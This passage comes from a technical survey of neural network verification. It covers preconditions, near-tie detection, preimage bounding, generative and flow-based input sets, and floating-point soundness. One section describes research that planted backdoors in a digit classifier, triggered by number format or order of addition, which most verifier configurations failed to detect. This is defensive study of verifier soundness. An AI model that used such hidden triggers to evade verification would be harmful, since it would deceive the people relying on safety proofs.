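| Lunar landing | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Aircraft rejoining a formation | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
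| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe returned the shortest list each time, although ε-ProVe was faster on the first two tasks. The second round of sampling was essential, because without it the lunar landing list had 190 boxes and 3.5% of their contents were wrong.

The guarantee's 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, so a program that tests 1,000 bad boxes may accept one on average. The guarantee also assumes that the samples are independent of the choice of box. This assumption fails for boxes that RF-ProVe accepts based on their training inputs, because it selected those boxes for containing only training inputs with the wanted label.

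A separate theorem guarantees coverage, but it assumes that the target region is a union of fairly large boxes, which rules out the diagonal bands. It also requires far more data than the experiments used. For trees of depth five, as in the tests, it needs over 1.4 million training inputs even when the network has only two input variables. The coverage figures in the table are therefore estimates from 10,000 samples.

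### Working backward from the output

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that produce them, so the unsafe inputs are the admitted inputs in the preimage of the near ties. Sampling methods find them by trying inputs. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, an algorithm that instead starts from the condition on the output and works backward through the network's weights. It computes an outer approximation, a region that certainly contains the whole preimage but may also contain other inputs.

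Ordinary bound propagation uses only the layers before a unit, and its ranges are almost useless when the precondition admits the whole input space. INVPROP also uses the condition on the output. Kotha and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x between −2 and 2 and the output

y = max(0, x) + max(0, x + 1).

Suppose we want to find the inputs that give an output between 1 and 1.02. The input range alone limits the first hidden unit to between −2 and 2. The output condition alone limits it to at most 1.02, because the other term can't be negative. Together, they limit it to between 0 and 0.01, because y is below 1 when x is negative and equals 2x + 1 otherwise.

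INVPROP reaches such conclusions by adding a penalty to the quantity it wants to bound. Write the output condition as g(x) ≤ 0. To find a lower bound on a unit's value q, the program computes a lower bound on

q + γ · g(x), for some γ ≥ 0.

For inputs that meet the condition, the penalty term is zero or negative, so the result is also a lower bound on q. When γ = 0, this is ordinary bound propagation. The program adjusts γ by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

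Tightening the range for one layer can now tighten the ranges for both earlier and later layers, so the verifier goes through the network repeatedly. The small network shows why one pass may not be enough. A near tie between classes 1 and 3 means that h1 lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Since a ReLU's output is never below its input, the input x1 − x2 is at most 0.3. To find the lower limit, the verifier uses the ReLU's straight upper line. This line starts at the lowest possible input, initially −1, and ends where input and output are both 0.3. It reaches an output of 0.1 a third of the way along, so the input must be at least −0.567. Redrawing the line from each new limit raises the limit to −0.278, then to −0.085 and then to 0.043. The unit must now be active, so its input equals its output, and x1 − x2 must lie between 0.1 and 0.3.

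To describe the preimage, INVPROP finds the lowest value that a chosen combination of the inputs takes over it. Each combination gives a flat boundary with the entire preimage on one side. The choice of combinations determines how closely these boundaries fit the preimage. Bounding x1 and x2 separately encloses the near ties between classes 1 and 3 in a box of area 0.81, about five times their true area of 0.16. Bounding x1 − x2 instead gives the band of near ties exactly.

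Kotha and colleagues used INVPROP to look for all inputs that a classifier labels confidently. They trained the classifier on two clusters of points in the plane, one per class, and gave it a third score for unfamiliar inputs, using random points far from the clusters as examples. A prediction counts as confident if the higher of the two class scores exceeds the third. An extra ReLU layer computes the higher class score, so the condition on the output stays linear.

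| Method | Area compared with the true region | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer solver | 1.47 times | 1,562 s |
| INVPROP, whole plane at once | 4.39 times | 3.8 s |
| INVPROP, plane split into quarters | 1.14 times | 12 s |

The result without splitting is poor because a single outer region with straight edges has to include the space between the clusters. The result with splitting shows that the network is confident only in a limited area, as its designers intended. However, the condition concerns whether an input looks familiar, so an input on which both class scores are high and exactly equal would count as confident. Finding near ties would require adding the condition that the two class scores differ by at most the tolerance.

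This experiment has only two input variables, but real classifiers have many more. In higher dimensions, Kotha and colleagues expect INVPROP to work best with simple boxes. The computation needed to refine every layer also grows with the square of the network's depth. The idea has still been useful for ordinary verification. When αβ-CROWN tightens its ranges by assuming that a counterexample exists, it can sometimes prove that there is none. On 116 difficult queries about an object detector with 167,000 neurons, this raised the number of proofs from 48 to 54.

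### Preconditions as a check on incoming data

A description of the safe inputs can also serve as a precondition. A deployed system would check whether each new input meets it and, if not, treat the prediction as unreliable. Ideally, this would be the weakest precondition, which admits exactly the inputs whose outputs meet the postcondition.

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) presents DeepInfer, a program that approximates the set of inputs for which the output is at least 0.95. It works back from this postcondition one layer at a time, using a least-squares inverse of each weight matrix, to get a limit for every input variable. It then counts how often validation data break each limit and uses the average as a threshold. For new data, a small decision tree compares the violations with this threshold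 and labels the prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain.

The backward step does not prove that every input within the limits it computes meets the postcondition, because a layer usually has no true inverse. Suppose the postcondition for the small network is that x1 − x2 is at least 0.3. The least-squares solution of x1 − x2 = 0.3 is x1 = 0.15 and x2 = −0.15, which gives the separate limits x1 ≥ 0.15 and x2 ≥ −0.15. The input (0.5, 0.5) satisfies both limits but violates the postcondition, because x1 − x2 is zero.

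Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 networks for tabular data such as bank and medical records. For the more accurate networks they report a recall of 0.98, meaning that DeepInfer trusted 98% of the correct predictions, though a program that trusted everything would have a recall of 1. On one diabetes network, DeepInfer trusted 118 of the 119 correct predictions and 33 of the 34 wrong ones. On 24 of the 29 networks it trusted more than 80% of the wrong predictions, so it would rarely have warned a user of those networks about a mistake.

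They also report a correlation of 0.88 between violations and wrong predictions. This seems to compare each network's total violations with its total wrong predictions, and the test sets range from 153 to 2,116 cases. Larger test sets naturally contain more of both, so the correlation is poor evidence that a violation identifies a wrong prediction. The published counts are also inconsistent, since one table lists 108 predictions as trusted by DeepInfer and another lists 151 for the same diabetes network.

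Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Boxes Preconditions for Deep Neural Networks*, take the opposite approach with PreBoxes, which keeps only boxes of inputs that a verifier can prove meet the postcondition. The program divides the input space into boxes, samples points along their edges, and sets aside any box where a sample violates the postcondition. It merges neighbouring boxes that look safe, then uses αβ-CROWN to try to prove the postcondition for each. It can then split the boxes that fail and try again. Every input in the final boxes therefore meets the postcondition, but many inputs outside them may meet it too.

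The share of safe inputs that PreBoxes finds varies widely. For a controller that balances a pole, it covered about 80% of the estimated safe region in around 20 seconds. For eight combinations of ACAS Xu network and property, it covered between 5% and 34% in ten minutes, so a system that rejected everything outside those boxes would reject most of the safe inputs.

In the small network, the largest box in class 1's corner where every margin is at least 0.1 has x1 at least 0.65 and x2 at most 0.35. It covers half of the inputs that class 1 wins by at least 0.1, and 18% of all inputs with a margin that large. Checking the margin directly is an easier way to detect near ties in incoming data. Proven boxes are more useful before deployment, when a designer wants to know under what conditions the network always gives a clear answer.

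### Share of volume and probability in use

The unsafe share depends on the precondition as much as on the network. Suppose the precondition limits inputs to the small network to the box with x1 between 0.6 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.4. The difference x1 − x2 is then at least 0.2, so an input in this box is a near tie only if the difference is at most 0.3. These inputs form a triangle in one corner, with an area of 0.005 out of the box's 0.16. The unsafe share is therefore about 3.1%, compared with 32% for the whole square. In the box with x1 between 0.9 and 1 and x2 between 0.7 and 0.8, the unsafe share is 100%.

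Marzari and colleagues note that the violation rate can be read as the probability of a violation when one draws inputs uniformly. Inputs in use are rarely uniform. Suppose that 90% of them fall in the box with the 3.1% share and the rest fall elsewhere in the square, with an even spread in each part. The probability of a near tie is then

0.9 × 0.031 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.066,

or 6.6%, because near ties fill 37.5% of the square outside that box.

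The difference can be much larger. If x1 and x2 come from two sensors that measure the same thing and always differ by less than 0.1, no input in use is a near tie. If a fault makes the first sensor read exactly 0.2 higher than the second, every input is an exact tie, even though the set of exact ties has zero area. The uniform distribution is even less relevant for images, because an image with random pixel values is almost certain to be noise.

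Volume also depends on how the inputs are recorded. Suppose a network is unsafe when a vehicle's speed exceeds 90% of its maximum. The unsafe inputs fill 10% of the range if the network receives speed, but 19% if it receives kinetic energy, because energy grows with the square of speed. The unsafe situations and the probability of meeting one are the same in both cases.

One can estimate that probability by running the network on recorded inputs and counting the near ties, which requires no labels. The calculation behind ε-ProVe also applies here. If 3,000 independent inputs contain no near tie, the probability of a near tie is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided that future inputs come from the same source. This bound does not apply to an attacker who can choose the input, because the attacker needs only one unsafe point, however small the region around it.

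## How restricting the inputs changes the failures found

Restricting the precondition to fewer inputs can change a verifier's answer from "violated" to "holds" even when the network stays the same. The table shows this for the small network, with a postcondition that always requires a margin above 0.1.

| Admitted inputs | Range of x1 − x2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole square | −1 to 1 | Violated in two diagonal bands |
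| x1 from 0.6 to 1, x2 from 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 1 | Violated only near the corner (0.6, 0.4) |
| x1 from 0.8 to 1, x2 from 0 to 0.3 | 0.5 to 1 | Holds, with a margin of at least 0.3 |

Admitting fewer inputs can remove counterexamples but never add any, so every network passes if the precondition excludes enough inputs. If the precondition admits every real input and some unreal ones, a proof covers all the real inputs, but a counterexample may be an image that would never occur in practice. If it admits only real inputs but not all of them, every counterexample is a failure on a real input, but the network may still fail on real inputs that a proof doesn't cover.

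Ideally, the precondition would admit exactly the inputs that can occur. For camera images this is very hard to write down as constraints, as Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, point out. Researchers use several substitutes:

| Precondition | What it admits | What it leaves out | Who or what vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small ball around a known example | Every small change to the example, including unnatural noise | Nearly all other examples of the class | The person who labelled the example and whoever chose the radius |
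| The output of a generative model | Whatever the model can produce | Real inputs that it never learned to produce | Its training data and the people who inspect its output |
| A typical pattern of active neurons | Anything that activates the right neurons, recognisable or not | Members of the class that activate other neurons | The network under test and its training data |
| A region of high estimated density | Inputs that a model rates as common | Rare inputs, and common ones that the model underrates | The density model and tests on held-out data |

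### Balls around known examples

The standard approach is to check local robustness around each input in a given set, as Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn describe in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. A person has labelled each image, and changes within a small ε usually leave it recognisable, so the correct class is rarely in doubt.

These balls contain almost none of the images the network will be given later. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, show a handwritten 1 from the MNIST test set whose nearest training image differs from it by 0.53 of the brightness range in at least one pixel. Changing the pixels of that training image by at most 0.2 can make the network label it an 8. Any ball around the training image that is large enough to include the test image therefore also includes an image that the network labels 8. The largest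 ε in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, far less than the distance between any two MNIST images of the same digit.

### Images from a generator

A generative model turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image that resembles its training data. Connecting its output to the classifier's input lets the verifier treat the two as a single network. The verifier then searches over latent vectors instead of pixels, so it checks only images the generator can produce.

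In *Verification of Neural Networks: Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) restricted the inputs to images produced by a separate generator for each digit. They measured how often a classifier gave a generated image the intended label. Three classifiers trained on the standard MNIST images scored about 99.8% on the ordinary test set and 98.9% to 99.4% on generated digits. The scores on generated digits fell to between 92.8% and 93.8% when the generators were also trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits.

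They also trained two sets of generators on separate collections of about 17,000 images per digit. The classifiers scored about the same on both, so the choice of individual training images seems to matter little. The kinds of image included still matter a lot, because if both collections lack a style of handwriting, both sets of generators can omit it and still produce identical scores.

To check for false images, Fijalkow and Gupta asked five people to judge 100 generated digits. The people correctly identified 96, and the other four were "rubbish" or misidentified. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so one of its figures is off by one.) With a sample this small, the true share of bad images could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. That may be tolerable for images drawn at random, but a verifier looks for the worst image in the set and may well return a bad one.

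A generator can also start from a particular input. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one street sign under varying amounts of snow. Its generator takes an image and a latent vector of limited size and produces altered versions of the image, all of which the classifier should label correctly. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) uses a similar approach for changes in pose and other visible attributes.

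In a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, one network generates an entire camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks that the two distances match. The generator has only five inputs, the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, so the verifier can split their ranges far more easily than those of thousands of pixels. However, the generated images form a surface of at most five dimensions, which has zero volume in the space of all images. A real photograph with a little camera noise will almost certainly lie off that surface, so a proof for the generated images does not cover it.

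Using a generator does not remove the unavoidable tie either. If the generator is continuous and the allowed latent vectors form a connected set, the generated images do too, so the earlier proof still applies. A generator trained on all ten digits is therefore useless for a query that forbids near ties. Such a query needs a separate generator for each class, or small sets of variations around individual images.

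### Patterns of active neurons

Geng and colleagues define the precondition by the states of the network's ReLU units. They run the training images of one digit through the classifier and record which units are active. The digit's pattern consists of the units that are in the same state, active or inactive, for at least a chosen share of the images. An input meets the precondition if every unit in the pattern is in that same state.

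Lowering the required share adds more units to the pattern, so fewer images can match all of them. Adding up the counts for the ten MNIST digits gives:

| Required share | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5% | 208 |
| 99% | 78.2% | 24 |
| 95% | 29.2% | 1 |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0 |

The best result was for the digit 1. With a required share of 99%, the pattern covered 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%) and none of other digits. The balls around training images covered no test images at all. Using Marabou, Geng and colleagues proved that the network labels every input that follows this pattern a 1.

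The proof required a stricter pattern that matched fewer test images. The looser pattern, with a required share of 100%, matched 99% of the test images of a 1. But within 0.2 of a single reference image, Marabou found inputs that matched it and that the network labelled 0, 2, 8 or 9. Proofs were harder to obtain for photographs. For seven CIFAR-10 images and changes of up to 0.12, even the strictest pattern tested allowed proofs for only three, and each proof ruled out just one wrong class.

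A more basic weakness is that the precondition depends on the network under test. An image that the network misclassifies may well activate unusual units, and the precondition would then exclude it. The pattern can also admit near ties. In the small network, every input in class 1 activates the first hidden unit and not the second. That pattern admits the half of the square where x1 exceeds x2, including the exact tie at (0.6, 0.4), and near ties make up 32% of that half. The proofs for MNIST show that the right class leads but not by how much, so a near-tie query would have to add a tolerance.

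### How VeriFlow describes typical images

Abu Zaid and colleagues designed VeriFlow to let a user choose how typical the admitted inputs must be. It is a flow model, a generative network that can run in both directions between images and latent vectors. Each image corresponds to exactly one latent vector, which has as many numbers as the image has pixels.

The main building block is a coupling layer. It leaves some of the numbers unchanged and uses them to calculate an amount to add to the others. One can reverse this by calculating the same amount and subtracting it. A flow for the small network's inputs could be

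x1 = 0.7 + 0.05 · z1

x2 = 0.3 + 0.05 · (z2 + max(0, z1)).

Given x1 and x2, the first equation yields z1 and the second then yields z2. Suppose the latent numbers follow a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−(|z1| + |z2|)). The most typical latent vectors are those with |z1| + |z2| at most some radius r, which form a diamond.

This flow shrinks every small area by the same factor of 400, so each input has 400 times the density of its latent vector. The ranking from most to least typical therefore stays the same, and the most typical 90% of latent vectors produce exactly the most typical 90% of inputs. This might not hold for a flow that stretched some areas more than others, because it could turn a common latent vector into a rare input.

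VeriFlow has the same constant factor throughout, and it uses only additions, multiplications and ReLUs. A verifier can therefore treat the flow and the classifier as one ReLU network and describe the admitted latent vectors by linear inequalities. In the example, x1 − x2 is never below 0.4 − 0.05r within the diamond, and some latent vector reaches that value. The lowest margins are:

| Admitted inputs | Radius r | Lowest margin | Margin always above 0.1? |
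|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical 1% | 0.149 | 0.193 | Yes |
| Most typical 50% | 1.68 | 0.116 | Yes |
| Most typical 90% | 3.89 | 0.006 | No |

The query holds for any share of the modelled distribution below about 59%. A user can therefore report how much of the distribution a proof covers, which they can't tell from a ball or an ordinary generator.

### Searching for low-confidence digits

In 2024 experiments, the VeriFlow team reduced MNIST digits to 10 × 10 pixels, trained one flow per digit and connected the flows to small classifiers with about 90% accuracy. They then checked the property described earlier, which uses the average-based formula and requires a confidence above 17 for every predicted 7 or 8.

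The classifier violated the property with and without the flow, but the counterexamples looked very different. When the precondition admitted every 10 × 10 image, the solver returned noise. When it admitted only the most typical 1% according to the flow, the solver returned images that resembled a 7 or an 8. An engineer can judge whether the classifier should give a clear answer for a digit-like image, but can learn little from noise about how the classifier will behave in use. The evidence is only a handful of pictures, so it doesn't establish how realistic the counterexamples usually are. The counterexamples also may not be near ties, because the formula compares the leading score with an average.

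With the same admitted images, the team raised the confidence threshold in steps from 1 to 15 and observed that the choice of threshold can lead to less typical counterexamples. Raising it can only add counterexamples, since an image that fails at 1 also fails at 15. At a low threshold, the solver has to find an image on which the classifier does very badly, but at a high one it can return any of a much larger number of images, whether or not they are typical. A stricter requirement can also turn a pass into a failure. The small network's box with a margin of at least 0.3 passes with a tolerance of 0.1 but fails with a tolerance of 0.3.

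A solver can stop early once it finds a counterexample, so the team measured run times on a property that holds, namely that the classifier labels every image in part of the most typical 1% of zeros as a 0. They compared Marabou with ERAN, which propagates ranges through the network. As the classifier grew from 1 to 15 layers, both tools' run times rose roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Both still finished within seconds, although Marabou took up to 70 times as long as ERAN.

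The size of the admitted set mattered much more. With a one-layer classifier, Marabou reached the 200-second time limit on a set that ERAN handled within 20 milliseconds. The team suspects that Marabou's preliminary range calculation almost solves the problem when the set is small but not when it is large. However, ERAN's speed helps only with proofs. Producing the digit-like counterexamples requires a solver like Marabou, whose run time grows quickly with the share of images admitted.

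In 2026, Abu Zaid and colleagues used full-size MNIST digits to check a different property, that no change of at most ε to any typical 0 should alter the predicted class. One such proof could replace separate checks of many images. With ε = 0.001, Marabou took 3.7 seconds to complete the proof, about as long as 170 separate checks with Marabou or 160 with αβ-CROWN. They suggest that a single proof could be faster than separate checks once more than about 20% of a digit's test images need checking.

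But the proof covered a small box instead of the intended set, because Marabou behaved erratically with several networks in one query. The box contained less than 1% of the typical images. The timings compare one check of the box with separate checks of images from it, so they don't show how long a proof for all typical zeros would take. Marabou's slowdown on larger sets in 2024 suggests that such a proof could take much longer.

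### When the confident answer is the failure

A classifier has no good basis for a firm answer on an input unlike anything in its training data, so one may want the opposite postcondition, which requires low confidence. The 2024 experiments included such a test for the digits 0 and 9, with a confidence threshold of 8. Without the flow, the solver returned noise that the classifier labelled with high confidence. With the flow, the solver returned unusual but digit-like images.

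The 2024 text describes the precondition for this test in two incompatible ways. It first says that the precondition admits a 9% tail of the distribution, leaving out the last 1% to keep the set bounded. This presumably means the images between the 90% and 99% levels. But the explanation of the results figure says that the precondition admits the most typical 1%, the same set as in the search for low-confidence digits.

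The first description fits the stated purpose and the "atypical" counterexamples. Under the second, the test would penalise a classifier for being confident about the most ordinary zeros. Abu Zaid and colleagues nevertheless use the second version as the example on their 2026 poster, where the question is whether all typical inputs classified as 0 have low confidence. The tail is the better choice for reproducing the test.

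With the example flow, the tail between 90% and 99% consists of latent vectors with |z1| + |z2| between 3.89 and 6.64. It includes the inputs (0.7, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.05), whose latent vectors give sums of 4 and 5. If the reversed postcondition requires a margin of at most 0.1, the first input satisfies it because it is an exact tie, but the second doesn't because class 1 leads by 0.45.

This also shows a problem with the reversal. The input (0.7, 0.05) is rare but further from the boundary than the most typical input, (0.7, 0.3). Similarly, a 7 with a crossbar may be rare in a training set but easy to recognize. The reversed condition makes more sense for inputs that belong to no class, such as a shoe shown to a digit classifier. The classifier that Kotha and colleagues used to test INVPROP has a separate score for unfamiliar inputs, so it can mark an input as unfamiliar without scoring two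 digits almost equally.

The tail is also harder to verify because it is a large diamond with a smaller one removed from the middle, which a single list of linear inequalities cannot describe. A designer who wants clear answers on typical inputs and near ties in the tail must leave a gap between the two sets, because the margin changes continuously and cannot be both above and below the tolerance where they meet.

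### What a learned precondition can hide

The main objection to all these methods is that a learned precondition may admit false inputs or exclude real ones. A false input can produce a false alarm, which someone can at least inspect. If the precondition excludes a real input, the proof can succeed even though the network fails on that input.

A learned precondition can cover most real inputs and still exclude every failure. Suppose the real inputs are spread evenly over the box with x1 from 0.6 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 0.4, where near ties fill a corner triangle that takes up about 3.1% of the area. A precondition that left out only that triangle would cover 96.9% of the real inputs, and the network would pass with no counterexamples. This overlap between excluded inputs and failures may not be a coincidence, because a density model leaves out the rarest inputs first, and the classifier had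 the fewest training examples of those.

Wu and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the generative model, but argue that counterexamples help to improve the model. A realistic counterexample reveals a fault in the classifier, while an unrealistic one means the generator needs more or better training data. Geng and colleagues similarly treat unrecognisable counterexamples as a reason to refine the neuron pattern. This approach works well for unrealistic inputs that the restriction lets in. It does not help with realistic inputs that the restriction leaves out, because a successful proof produces no counterexample to examine.

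*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a mismatch between specification and reality as common and often unavoidable in formal verification. It proposes that people check the generative model as well as the counterexamples. People can easily recognise a bad image, as the test with 100 generated digits showed, but would find it much harder to notice that a generator never produces a certain kind of good image.

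Earlier work offers some protection against omissions. It proved that if training reaches a low enough error, the type of generator that Wu and colleagues use can, with high probability, come within a small distance β of a real altered image. By the margin-to-distance bound, if every generated image has a margin above τ + Lβ, any real image within β of one of them has a margin above τ. In the small network, where L = 2, a margin above 0.2 on the generated inputs would guarantee a margin above 0.1 on real inputs up to 0.05 away. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* warns that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice.

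Abu Zaid and colleagues test their flows on real images. They run each image backwards through the flow and add up the absolute values of its latent coordinates. This sum should follow the distribution the model assumes. For the digit 0, the observed and assumed cumulative distributions differed by at most 3.75 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Results for other digits were similar, though not all passed the test.

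A second group of tests checks whether the latent vectors point in all directions equally, as the model also assumes. The flows failed these tests. Only about half of the 784 latent numbers were positive about as often as negative, and the test of overall direction gave a p-value of practically zero. Some parts of the "typical" region therefore seem to contain no real digits. Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the learned region contains the truly typical images and some false ones, and in their poster they call such regions "admissible for verification".

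A proof would be safe if the learned region contained every typical image, but the tests show only that about the right share of real images falls inside it. The region could leave out some common zeros and include rarer ones instead, with the same test results.

Solvers tend to return extreme points, which can lie in empty parts of the region. With 100 latent numbers and the Laplace distribution, the most typical 1% forms a diamond with a radius of about 78. At one of its corners, a single number is 78 and the other 99 are zero. In a random sample, the largest of the 100 numbers is usually about 5. The corner counts as typical because its density is high enough, but hardly any samples fall near it. In 2024, the VeriFlow team found that such points often decode to unrealistic images. Their most promising results came from a different latent distribution, in which the sum of the absolute values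 does not grow with the number of pixels.

If the errors in the distribution of the sum are moderate, Abu Zaid and colleagues recommend adjusting the radius until the region contains the desired share q of a separate set of real images. (One passage gives the share as 1 − q, which contradicts their definition.) A proof then covers that share of the real images and infinitely many variations of them, regardless of any other errors in the flow.

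The share of real inputs that a proof covers also limits how common near ties can be in use. If a proof rules out near ties for 90% of real inputs, they can make up at most 10% of all inputs, apart from sampling error. If it covers only the most typical 1%, near ties could still make up as much as 99%. Counting near ties among recorded inputs gives a much better estimate, but the proof also covers variations that were never recorded.

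Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, note that testing with generative models finds more meaningful faults but still provides no deterministic guarantee. They also warn that a photo-realistic simulated image is not necessarily like a real one. As another safeguard, they recommend a monitor that checks each input at run time. It compares the network's behaviour with boxes built from earlier good and bad decisions, and accepts the new decision only if it falls in a box built from good ones.

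A flow makes it easy to check whether the proof covers an incoming image. The system can run the image backwards through the flow and add up the absolute latent values. If the sum is within the radius used in the proof, the proof applies to that image, even if the flow models real images poorly. Errors in the flow then lead to unnecessary rejections instead of hidden failures. An ordinary generator has no such inverse, so the system must search to find out whether the generator could have produced a given image.

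The check is only practical if the proof covers most inputs. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a monitor that rejects every input makes any network safe but useless. If the verified set contained only the most typical 1%, the system would reject about 99% of ordinary digits.

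## Whether a result about near ties holds for the running network

Most neural network verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the computer running it rounds them. A standard 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits, and a 64-bit one about sixteen. An error in the last digit rarely matters when one class leads clearly, but at a tie it determines which class the program picks.

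In the small network, (0.6, 0.4) is a tie in exact arithmetic. But 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 have no exact binary form, so the computer stores the nearest numbers it can.

| Input | Exact arithmetic | 64-bit numbers | 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | Classes 1 and 3 tie | Class 3 leads by 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Class 1 leads by 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| (0.2, 10⁻²⁰) | Class 3 leads by 10⁻²⁰ | Classes 1 and 3 tie | Classes 1 and 3 tie |

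A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would therefore report a tie at (0.6, 0.4) that the running network does not have, and miss the network's actual tie at (0.2, 10⁻²⁰). Bugs in the verifier can cause a third kind of error, a false proof that a set of inputs is safe when it contains an unsafe one. Rounding usually shifts scores very slightly, but a bug can hide a violation of any size.

### Sums that depend on the order of addition

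Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Szász and colleagues illustrate this with large numbers that cancel. Above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ has no effect:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

The same thing happens with numbers of ordinary size. Suppose the score of class A is the sum of 1, 0.00000005 and −1, and class B always scores 0.00000002. If a 32-bit program adds from left to right, the sum of the first two numbers rounds to 1, so A scores 0 and B leads. If the program adds 1 and −1 first, A scores 0.00000005 and leads. The order of addition changes the prediction even though the weights and the input are the same.

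*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) describes an order as a series of steps, each replacing two of the remaining numbers with their rounded sum. By this definition, three numbers have 3 possible orders and ten have about 2.6 billion, although many of these consist of the same additions done at different times.

The order can change unintentionally. *TAO* (2025) lists causes such as merging several operations into one and changing how a system schedules parallel work. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, does not prescribe an order. The same file can therefore produce different scores on different machines.

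### Theoretical and deployed networks

Szász and colleagues distinguish the theoretical network, a function on real numbers, from the deployed network, which is what a particular combination of hardware, software and number format computes. If the order of addition varies between runs, the deployed network can produce different outputs for the same input, and a property holds only if every possible output satisfies it.

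Many verifiers account for their own rounding errors by rounding the ends of each range outward. Szász and colleagues prove that such a range always contains the theoretical output but may not contain every output the deployed network can produce. For example, a verifier that computes 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ from left to right in 64-bit arithmetic makes no rounding errors, so its range contains only 2. A program that starts with 2⁵³ and adds each 1 separately loses both to rounding and outputs 0. The verifier could cover all outputs by finding the orders of addition that give the lowest and highest results, but Szász and colleagues suspect that this is NP-hard.

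To test existing verifiers, they took a classifier of handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy and inserted a neuron that adds constants like these. If the sum differs from its expected value, a backdoor changes the network's predictions and accuracy falls to 0.11%. One backdoor design reacts to the number format and three react to the order of addition. They ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two kinds of processor and batches of one or ten images. They also ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the networks using 100 test images.

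| What triggers the backdoor | Environments that triggered it | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | One format, by design | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder to detect | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest to detect | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With one library on a graphics processor, changing only the batch size reduced the easy version's accuracy from 98.11% on batches of ten images to 0.11% on single images. All the verifiers detected this version because their ranges, calculated in the default order, happened to include the altered sum. The hardest version adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³ and −2⁵³, and few orders produce a range wide enough to reveal the problem.

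These are sabotaged networks with enormous weights, so the experiment proves that the guarantee can fail but does not show how often it fails for ordinary networks. Manino and colleagues provide some evidence on that from 208 queries in the annual competition for which verifiers had found counterexamples. They translated the networks into C code, and for 206 of the queries at least one counterexample still worked in the running program. The failure rate of about 1% comes from small networks and a single implementation. It would presumably be much higher for queries about exact ties, where the slightest rounding matters. Manino and colleagues had no similar way to check the verifiers' proofs and had to trust them.

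### Verifying the program code

One solution is to verify the program itself, where the number format and the order of operations are explicit. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single functions to whole networks. They established nearly all the correct answers beforehand by designing programs with known answers, trying every possible 32-bit input, or running known counterexamples.

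Some of the programs test properties that can fail because of rounding. The function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 but about 0.93749994 for an input of about 15.000003. SoftSign can therefore reverse the order of two nearly equal values.

With 15 minutes per program, the verifiers were right in 11% of runs on average and wrong in 3%. The rest were inconclusive. CBMC solved the most programs, 371, but reported 121 violations that did not exist. PeSCo declared 34 programs safe and was wrong about 10 of them. ESBMC solved 162 without a mistake. Its 2025 version solved 231 but got 10 wrong, and its 2026 version solved only 114, again without a mistake.

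Size was the main obstacle. The average success rate was 42% on single layers, but 3% and 0% on the two groups of networks from the neural network competition. Those networks have only 64 to 512 neurons, so code-level verification is far from working on an ordinary image classifier.

Functions such as the exponential are a further problem because their rounding depends on the mathematical library. Manino and colleagues supplied the code of one such library to CBMC and another tool, Pinaka, which eliminated almost all their wrong answers on the programs that use these functions. The dependence on the library is a practical reason to define near ties by the scores of a ReLU network instead of softmax probabilities, which require exponentials.

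### Testing verifiers with planted counterexamples

A false proof can go unnoticed until somebody finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 competition, in which Marabou reported proofs for every query in a set about image transformers. No other tool could refute the proofs, but they later turned out to be unsound. The benchmark avoids this problem by using networks with deliberately planted counterexamples.

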